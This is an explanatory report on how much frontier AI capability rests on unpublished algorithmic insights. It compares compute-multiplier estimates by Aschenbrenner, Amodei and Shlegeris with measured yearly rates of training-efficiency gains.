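# How much frontier AI capability rests on unpublished algorithmic insights

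## What an unpublished algorithmic insight is, and how its value is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies improve their models partly by using more computation and partly by finding better ways to use it, and they now keep many of those methods secret. Some people close to the industry estimate that the secret methods are worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computation. If so, a company whose methods leaked would lose most of its lead, and a rival that obtained them could do without most of the chips. Otherwise, a company's lead depends mainly on its chips, and keeping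 methods secret makes little difference.

Outsiders cannot directly check claims about the value of unpublished methods. They do not know the methods, and often they do not know how much computation a company used, which they would need to infer the methods' value from the model's quality. Every estimate is therefore indirect, and different estimates often measure different quantities under the same name.

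### How developers build a model

To build a model, developers first collect text and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form that can be used for training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in this material by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give answers that people prefer. More recent models are also trained on problems with checkable solutions, which teaches them to reason at length before they reply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training generally takes large amounts of compute and data, while data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning take a great deal of human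 labour.

An algorithmic insight is a finding about how to make a good choice at some stage of developing a model. It may concern the layout of the network (its architecture), how to split a compute budget between a larger model and more data, which web pages to discard, or what to reward in post-training. An insight is unpublished until its discoverer makes it public, even if someone else has found it too. There is no clear line between algorithmic insights and engineering, such as keeping many thousands of chips working in step for months.

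### The turn away from publication

Until about 2022, the leading laboratories described much of this work openly. Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3 in 2020. That changed with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's documentation of its later models is spread across system cards, launch posts and model pages. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reported that after the release of ChatGPT, top AI firms asked employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing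 papers, and that Anthropic said it would keep publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times story of April 2025, recalls that Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Financial Times story drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The length of the embargo may hint at how long DeepMind expects such findings to matter, though it could equally be a compromise with scientists who want to publish.

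*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These scores are only roughly comparable, because the researchers began asking companies for reports in 2024 and changed many of the indicators in 2025. The index is more useful here for what it found about model inputs, where companies are most opaque about training data and training compute. Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies do not always withhold information to protect an insight, however. They face copyright suits over training data (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and a developer may prefer not to list its sources for that reason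 alone.

### The compute multiplier

Researchers usually express the value of a method as the compute it saves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of an innovation with a compute multiplier of 2, which lets a developer reach a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. With a multiplier of 3, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute as before to train a model that would otherwise have required three times as much. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier.

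*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the multiplier, which it calls the compute-equivalent gain. If an old training algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs C / f(C) to reach the same level, the gain is f(C). It is written as a function because the saving can change with the amount of compute. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the type of network that preceded it in language modelling, grew with compute, which makes it a scale-dependent gain.

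The multiplier also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that use increasing amounts of compute and a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The multiplier for these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with an LSTM, but stays at 2 when they are compared with an ordinary Transformer. A claim that a laboratory's secrets are "worth 10x" is therefore incomplete without a scale and a reference method. For a secret's competitive value, the natural reference is whatever rivals use now, which may be far better than the methods of five years ago.

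*LeRoPE* (2026), which changes how a Transformer keeps track of word order, shows how researchers measure a compute multiplier when the method is public. The researchers trained models of several sizes with the standard technique and with their own, plotted each model's final prediction error against the compute used, and read off how much more compute the standard technique would need to match the new one. A multiplier of 1.2 would mean 20% more. The estimate is somewhat imprecise even with full access, because neighbouring model sizes differ by a factor of ten or more in compute, and the paper acknowledges that drawing straight lines across such gaps overstates the multiplier.

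Outsiders lack both curves for closed models. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²³ operations for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI disclosed no such figures for GPT-4 or its successors, so researchers who include those models must rely on third-party estimates. An observer who estimates the training compute at half its true value will conclude that the developer's methods are twice as efficient as they are.

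The measure has limits even where the data are good. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that developers apply after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved a benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But each technique helped on different tasks, so a fivefold gain on one test may not carry over to another. The multiplier also leaves out methods that save time or energy without reducing the number of operations, and methods that mainly keep a large run from failing. Amodei uses "multiplier" more loosely. He includes running a model more efficiently on its hardware and treats new generations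 of hardware as having the same effect, so his multipliers are hard to compare with those in academic papers.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different distortion. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that such a saving depends on someone having already trained a larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without raising the best capability that a given amount of compute can reach.

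### Software progress, advantage and secrets

Discussions of secret methods run together four quantities that can differ greatly in size.

Software progress is the widest of them. It covers the whole fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, whoever caused it and whether or not they published. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same training compute, yet the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Published ideas from across the field, better data and OpenAI's private work all contributed to that difference, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Ho regards the usual label, "algorithmic progress", as something of a misnomer because he thinks much of the gain comes from data.

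A developer's efficiency advantage is the extra performance it gets from the same compute as other developers at the same date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, although their uncertainty range includes no advantage. They attribute such developer effects to fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and good engineering. None of these has to be secret. DeepSeek has published several of its best-known techniques, and a company can keep an advantage after publishing because competitors still lack its datasets and engineers.

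Another part of the advantage comes from what the developer has not published, such as OpenAI's training recipe for GPT-4 in March 2023. The public did not have the recipe, but researchers at Google DeepMind or Anthropic may have already arrived at similar choices. If so, OpenAI's secrecy kept the recipe from universities and smaller companies without putting its closest competitors at a disadvantage.

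The exclusive part is what rivals have not found for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models described above, without explaining how it was trained. For a while the recipe was exclusive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own recipe.

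A company that publishes its methods loses only the advantage from those its rivals had not already found. Suppose that a company's unpublished methods are together worth a multiplier of 3, and that its main rival has independently found some of them, worth a multiplier of 2. If the company published everything, the rival would gain a factor of 1.5. A start-up that had found none of the methods would gain the full 3 if it had the data and staff to use them. Because the weakest rivals usually have the most to gain, withholding methods may matter little between two leading laboratories and much more for everyone behind them. A company's measured advantage over other developers sets a ceiling on these figures only if the company has no weakness elsewhere that hides some of the value of its unpublished methods.

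### Two meanings of "rests on"

The claim that frontier capability rests on secrets can mean that secrets account for a large share of what the models can do, or of the leader's advantage over its rivals. These shares can be very different. In an invented example, a leader trains with 1,000 units of compute, uses common methods that multiply its effective compute by 10, and has exclusive methods that multiply it by another 3. The leader has 30,000 units of effective compute, while a rival with the same chips and common methods has 10,000. The exclusive methods account for the whole gap, but only a factor of 3 in the leader's 30-fold gain from algorithms.

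Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows by the same factor, so the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. On that scale, the leader is about 4.5 powers of ten above a model that uses one unit of compute and the old methods. The exclusive methods account for about half a power of ten, or 11% of the total, but for all of the lead over the rival. If the rival had only 500 units of compute, the lead would be sixfold and the exclusive methods would account for about 60% of it.

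The 11% also depends on the starting point. Measured from a model that already had 100 units of compute and all the common methods, the same secrets would make up 32% of the leader's progress. Their share of the lead over a given rival does not change with the starting point.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of the benchmark performance of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, to the scale of its training compute, and only a modest part to anything specific to the company. This result bears on how much unpublished insights contribute to a model's absolute performance. It doesn't establish whether they determine which of two laboratories with similar budgets comes out ahead.

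### Know-how that is hard to write down

A laboratory knows more than the methods it could publish or withhold, and much of this other knowledge is about which ideas fail. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company that has run the large experiments knows which ideas to drop. A rival that read its papers would learn about the few ideas that worked, but would still have to run experiments to rule out the others. Gundlach and colleagues note that the opposite is also possible. An algorithm could hurt performance at small scale and improve it at large scale, and only a developer with a great deal of compute would discover that.

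Other know-how consists of choosing the right training settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with stochastic gradient descent, a simple training procedure, when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Another group used the right settings and got the same procedure to perform nearly as well as the standard one. OpenAI wrote that extensive tuning was not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, and that a large focus of the project was building systems that behave predictably as they grow. Those systems let it forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. A reader could understand the description of that forecast without being able to build the systems behind it.

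The compute multiplier understates the value of what insiders know because it captures little of the benefit of knowing which approaches fail. It counts operations in the final training run, whereas knowledge of failed approaches saves operations in earlier experiments, which use most of laboratories' compute.

Such knowledge also spreads without publication when people change jobs. Fortune, citing the talent-data firm Zeki, reports that of those who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If know-how spreads this easily, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments for each final training run than the leaders do. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers. MiniMax's spending fit the pattern but Z.ai's did not, and with only three companies in the comparison, Epoch AI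 called the evidence inconclusive.

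## What insiders claim the secrets are worth

Very few people have seen a leading laboratory's unpublished methods, and those who have rarely estimate their value in public. The existing estimates vary widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that American laboratories' secrets could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes a steady run of mostly small multipliers on compute and ranks chips ahead of secrets. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who works outside the laboratories but talks to their staff constantly, thinks that everything an employee learns inside one is worth about two and a half months of foresight. These views differ partly because the three were not all valuing the same thing.

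### Aschenbrenner: ten to a hundred times the compute

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match skilled people at most kinds of intellectual work. He wanted the American government to treat the laboratories' methods as military secrets, and he estimated what those methods would be worth to China.

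He estimated that algorithms become more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a given capability needs roughly a third of the compute it needed a year earlier. He also counted gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. He assumed that American laboratories would by default be years ahead, and concluded that if they kept those years of gains to themselves, a Chinese developer would need 10 to 100 times as much compute to build an equal model. Leaving unhobbling aside, rivals would have to miss two years of gains entirely to need ten times the compute, and four years to need a hundred times.

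Half an order of magnitude is the pace of the whole field, and it becomes an American advantage only if Chinese researchers fail to make the same discoveries. Aschenbrenner expected them to fail because almost all frontier progress now happened inside laboratories that had stopped publishing, but other researchers can still discover an unpublished method independently.

Aschenbrenner compared his figure with the effect of American export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. He guessed that the controls make compute about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. At his rate, a factor of three is about one year of progress, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls. This comparison holds if the controls act like a price rise. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, treats them as a limit on quantity, because smugglers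 can bring in tens of thousands of chips but a purchase of a million would be very hard to hide. A developer that cannot get the chips at any price loses much more than a factor of three in compute, and chips could then matter more than secrets.

Aschenbrenner's second argument, which he thought might be even more important, was that the laboratories were running out of text to train on, and that after that more compute would not produce better models. He wrote that they were looking for a new way to train, using reinforcement learning and artificially generated data, and that a country without it would be stuck however many chips it had. The value of such a secret can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, because no amount of extra compute would replace it.

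This argument has had one test, reasoning models, which were the first big change in training after the essay appeared. Several rivals released their own within months of OpenAI. Amodei explained that the new stage of training was so young that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pre-trained model could catch up cheaply. He expected this to end as companies raised their spending on the new stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. If he is right, a new paradigm is easiest to copy soon after its discovery, which is when Aschenbrenner thought its secrecy would matter most.

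Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead of everyone else, and closed models far ahead of open ones, within a couple of years. He argued that open models were good in 2024 because everyone had published everything until a couple of years earlier, so a company with enough money could build a decent model from public recipes. Now that publication had ended, he expected that to change. Shlegeris, writing in 2026, still judged that open-weight models were not that far behind. But Aschenbrenner's prediction depended on the secrets not leaking, and he forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. If the gap fails to open, it could therefore be because there was little to steal or because someone stole it.

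He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell securities, as evidence that companies could guard their methods. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough to wipe out their firm's alpha, the return it earns above the market's, yet the firms keep their edge. He thought that many AI secrets were just as compact, and that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access to the most important ones. The analogy illustrates how small a secret can be, but it misleads about the effect of a leak. A trading edge disappears when others use it because their trades move the price, whereas a company whose training method is copied loses its lead but keeps its capability.

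Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who guessed that China was already getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. If he was right, secrets could not have explained any lead that American companies held in 2024, since both sides would have had them. That would not defeat Aschenbrenner's argument, because the secrets he cares about most are the breakthroughs for AGI, which he believed the laboratories were only then developing.

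### Amodei: mostly small multipliers, and chips first

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many compute multipliers, most of about 1.2x, some of about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x. He guessed that such improvements now cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, compared with the 1.68-fold rate his team estimated in 2020. If the gains multiply together, eight 1.2x discoveries or two 2x discoveries would be enough for a year's progress at the fourfold rate, without any single large breakthrough. One 10x discovery would equal about twenty months of progress.

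Like his multipliers, the essay's fourfold figure seems to cover hardware as well as algorithms. Two months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he attributed the same fall to better algorithms.

Published methods offer a check on the size of the multipliers. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, and his colleagues trained a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with and without several well-known techniques. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three of the techniques together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. Its literature survey includes much larger gains, of 10 to 50, but these came almost entirely from the Transformer and its derivatives and appeared only at large scale. A secret could therefore give a multiplier of 10, but the clearest known example of a gain that large, the Transformer, is public.

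Amodei used his fourfold rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3, the model behind DeepSeek's reasoning system, was not exceptional. Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. After most of a year, he expected an equal model to cost a third or a quarter as much. DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse, by a factor of about 2 in compute, so a cost one-eighth of the American figure would have been normal. DeepSeek reported about $6 million, which was on the trend at best. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost.

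Amodei was writing about chips, but his conclusion is also relevant to secrets. At a fourfold yearly rate of improvement, a lag of seven to ten months corresponds to a compute multiplier of roughly 2 to 3, and some of the lag must come from DeepSeek's smaller budget. This calculation assumes, as Amodei did, that DeepSeek described its training accurately. He declined to comment on reports that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of American models. If it did, the gap in methods would be larger than the lag indicates. He also expected American companies to match DeepSeek's efficiency without copying it, because they were making the same kind of progress. If so, much of each year's improvement is common to several companies even when none of them publishes it.

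Amodei's best-known remark on the subject comes from a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He was asking the government to help protect American companies from industrial espionage, and he added that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding.

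A secret worth $100 million may have a small or a large multiplier, depending on the size of the training run. A method with a multiplier of 1.2 makes a training run as good as one that costs 20% more, so on a $500 million run it is worth $100 million. A multiplier of 2 has the same value on a $100 million run. Training budgets were in or near this range when he spoke, so most of his $100 million secrets could be the small discoveries that every frontier company makes regularly. A secret's dollar value also rises with training budgets while its multiplier stays the same. Aschenbrenner valued the future secrets of AGI at hundreds of billions of dollars by assuming a hundredfold efficiency gain and clusters costing tens or hundreds of billions.

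Amodei takes nearly the opposite view to Aschenbrenner on the relative importance of secrets and chips. In the CFR talk, his first request to the government was export controls, which he called the most important policy for national security in any field. Help against espionage came third. He reasons that companies use their efficiency gains to build better models instead of saving the money. However efficient the methods are, a developer with more chips gets a better model, so better methods make the chip race more important. He said that spending on training was growing about tenfold a year while costs fell fourfold. Together these make a fortyfold yearly increase in effective spending, and falling costs account for about 38% of it on a logarithmic scale. Secret methods account for less than that, because published methods also lower costs.

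Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, would have been among the people best placed to benefit from leaked American methods. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), he said the embargo on high-end chips was his company's main constraint.

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the largest lead he could imagine for the United States was a couple of years. At Aschenbrenner's rate, two years of exclusive progress is worth a factor of 10, the bottom of his range, but only if the whole lead comes from methods and none from chips. Both men think know-how has value apart from the finished model. Amodei said in the same interview that running a stolen model would not be very difficult but using it to develop the next one would be much harder. Aschenbrenner had written that GPT-4's parameters would do little for China without the recipe behind them.

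In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a view he had first written down in 2017, that cleverness and new techniques don't "matter very much" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, 2026). He listed seven things that do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that developers can keep scaling up, and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. He saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

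This can be reconciled with his multipliers. Companies hold unpublished knowledge about choosing good data, designing objectives and keeping a large run stable, so secrets can still matter a great deal within his seven factors. He doubts that progress depends on someone inventing a fundamentally new method, the kind of secret Aschenbrenner most feared losing. Asked about competition, Amodei told Patel that he expected three or perhaps four leading companies, because entry takes so much capital and expertise. He did not mention secret methods as a barrier.

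### Shlegeris: two and a half months of foresight

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), by Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares an employee's access to a frontier company's private information with a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise learn *n* months from now. He asks what value of *n* would make him indifferent between the two. His median guess is 2.5 months, and he reports that the company staff he has asked give a similar middle estimate.

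If Shlegeris's 2.5 months applied to training methods, it would equal a multiplier of about 1.3 at Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's yearly rate. That is far below 10, but the conversion is unfair because Shlegeris was judging how much the information would help him make AI safer. A trick that cuts training costs by a third may be very valuable to a competitor and teach a safety researcher nothing. He ranks knowledge of how companies train their models to behave well and handle the failures as most useful, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do, with algorithms and architecture last.

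His starting point was also unusual, because he hears industry rumours and constantly talks to researchers at the laboratories, some of whom occasionally let slip what sound to him like important proprietary secrets. The same access would be worth more to an engineer in a country or company without those contacts.

On commercial value, Shlegeris doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He adds that open-weight developers reveal much of how they train, though they usually keep their data mixtures secret. Anyone could draw this inference from the quality of public models. He concedes in a footnote that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly by distillation from closed ones, so the gap in capability understates how far behind their methods are.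 He does not estimate by how much.

One commenter on the post had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that methods spread between labs much more than from labs to open developers. The commenter could not reconcile this with the good performance of open models, and suggested that distillation might contribute more than Shlegeris implied, that the open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Another agreed with Shlegeris that the labs had few important secrets, and attributed most of the gap to compute and to open developers training on test questions. Neither gave evidence that would decide between these explanations. A third pointed out that a crystal ball that showed a lab's results would be worth less than being able to run experiments there.

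### Who could know, and who gains

None of the three men described a secret that is still in use, which would be hard to do without revealing it. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, but he got his 10x to 100x figure by multiplying a general trend by an assumed lead, which an outsider could also have done. Amodei's account of the multipliers is closer to firsthand evidence because he can see what his own company finds. But he told Patel that managing 2,500 people makes it much harder for him to have concrete research insights than it was two or three years earlier.

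Someone inside one company also cannot see whether its rivals already have the same method. According to hearsay reported by Shlegeris, OpenAI wrongly assumed that other companies knew how it trained its reasoning models. A company can just as easily make the opposite mistake and guard a method that its competitors also use. To know which methods are exclusive, a person has to have seen inside more than one company. Researchers who have moved between laboratories often have, but they have good legal reasons to keep quiet.

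Amodei has a commercial interest in most of what he says about secrets. When he gave the $100 million figure, he was asking for government protection, and a higher figure strengthened the request. When he argued that DeepSeek was merely on trend, he was defending both export controls, which hold back a competitor, and the idea that expensive American models were worth their cost. His claim that compute matters more than technique suits a company that must raise very large sums for chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, noted his admission that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Liang had reason to blame chips, since that explanation reflects well on his engineers and supports the case against the embargo. Aschenbrenner was campaigning for much tighter security, and large estimates helped him. Shlegeris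 may have the least to gain, although he has chosen to work outside the companies and might like to believe that he misses little there.

These interests don't make the claims false, and researchers can check several of the claims independently. Data on past models should show the yearly rate of efficiency gains, and experiments can measure the multipliers for published methods. The gap between open and closed models only partly tests Aschenbrenner's prediction, because he attached a condition about leaks. No outsider can check the $100 million figure without seeing the secrets.

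The largest claims are about the future and are the hardest to check. Aschenbrenner was estimating the value of methods that the laboratories would develop between 2024 and the arrival of AGI. Shlegeris puts a small value on inside information today, but he also expects it to become much more valuable if AI systems begin to speed up AI research sharply. He argues that a company whose own models did much of its research might get well ahead of its competitors and then feel less pressure to release those models. Outsiders would learn less about the company's work at a time when each month of that work mattered more.

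## How fast training has become more efficient: estimates from past models

Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year and Amodei's factor of four both describe software progress, which researchers have tried to measure from existing models. For each model they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute. Companies often do not disclose the compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so there is little usable data and the results vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A government that regulated training runs above a fixed amount of compute would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 9 over two years at the slowest of these rates, and by a factor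 of 3,600 at the fastest, to keep covering the same capability.

### Drawing a line or fitting an equation

The simpler method starts from a fixed level of capability. Researchers find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and plot these models' compute against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed has fallen.

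The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Alibaba trained the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and by six, then adding 10% for post-training, gives about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Compute fell by a factor of 11 between the two models, which compounds to about 47x over a full year.

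Such a rate depends heavily on the compute estimates. If the smaller model used twice as much compute as estimated, the rate would be 15x per year, and if it used half as much as estimated, the rate would be 140x. Fitting a line through more models makes the rate less sensitive to one bad estimate, but MIRI had eight or fewer models at most capability levels.

The second method uses all the models at once. Researchers assume an equation, in its simplest form:

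capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer at the end of that year needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability. The estimate depends on correctly dividing the observed improvement between compute and software, which is hard because later models usually had both more compute and better software. Researchers who underestimate k attribute too much of the improvement to software.

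### The 2024 estimate

The best-known result comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 400 language models and used the 231, from 2012 to 2023, that had enough information. They measured capability by how well each model predicted the text in three standard collections, two of them from Wikipedia.

Their equation starts from a known scaling law, in which prediction error falls with diminishing returns as a model gains parameters and training data. They also assumed that better methods multiply the effective number of parameters and amount of data by a constant factor each year. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose among them mainly by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the chosen version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4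 months, a fall of about 2.7x a year.

The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. After updating the data, Ho and colleagues published a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or efficiency gains of 1.5x to 64x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a 2024 study's range of 2x to 6x a year, close to what the narrower interval implies.

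Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, also used this analysis to attribute 60–95% of performance gains to more compute and training data and 5–40% to new algorithms. The algorithms' share shrank after compute growth sped up around 2018. The Transformer brought gains equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. The estimate covers only pre-training, and Epoch AI warned that compute and algorithms had improved together for so long that their contributions were difficult to separate.

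*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose writer claims no expertise in training language models, argues that the 8-month figure is mostly an artefact. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, the equation would show progress even in years when developers discovered nothing and only built larger Transformers. The post estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have totalled less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the correction of one early mistake in how developers scaled it.

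The post checks this against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post's rough breakdown is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting the training to the hardware and 8x from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100x, or about 1.9x a year. The breakdown is guesswork, and GPT-2 is so small by current standards that any gains growing with scale would hardly show in this comparison.

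### Estimates since 2025

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 of them into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores by 179 models. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different tests. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

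Three families of Meta's Llama models were used to separate the effect of compute from that of software. Meta trained the four models in each family with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k, the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b, the part of capability attributed to software, rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

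That figure depends on twelve models from three families, which give different rates. Llama 2 implies 4x and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1x to 50x. The researchers doubted the Llama 3.1 result, in which extra compute seemed to help unusually little, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried other methods. When they estimated k from all the models together instead of within families, the rate at the frontier fell to 2.7x. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20x. Lines through the models that used the least compute gave rates between 2x and 400x, with a median of about 10x.

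MIRI used only lines, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The median line fell by 16x a year. An average across levels, weighted by the analyst's judgement, came to 57x, rounded to "60×" in the title. After considering the other literature, MIRI expected 20x overall for the coming year.

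Prices can be used to estimate efficiency gains when data on training compute is missing. In a separate 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen by 5x to 10x a year for frontier models. When they looked only at open-weight models, to remove the effects of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware, the remaining decline was about 3x a year.

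This rate is close to the 2024 estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes as agreement between measurements of training costs and running costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the match as a coincidence. It argues that running costs fall mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones, which doesn't make the large ones cheaper to train. Both estimates have such wide intervals that the match is weak evidence for either view.

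Anson Ho, a lead researcher on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI and guessed that efficiency improves 10x a year once post-training is counted. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day. He was also uneasy that 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models' algorithms do not look very different. This is one reason he credits much of the gain to data.

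| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023; fitted equation | 2.7x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models on 38 benchmarks; fitted equation | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025; fitted lines | 16x (median), 57x (weighted) | 2x–200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of running open-weight models | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x |
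| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from the literature | 10x | 2x–50x |

### Why the estimates disagree

The largest estimates measure something different from the others. MIRI measured catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is how much better the best models would become each year if compute stayed the same. Catching up should usually be faster, because followers can train on the leading model's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. The compute needed for a known capability could therefore fall 16x a year while the frontier advanced much more slowly.

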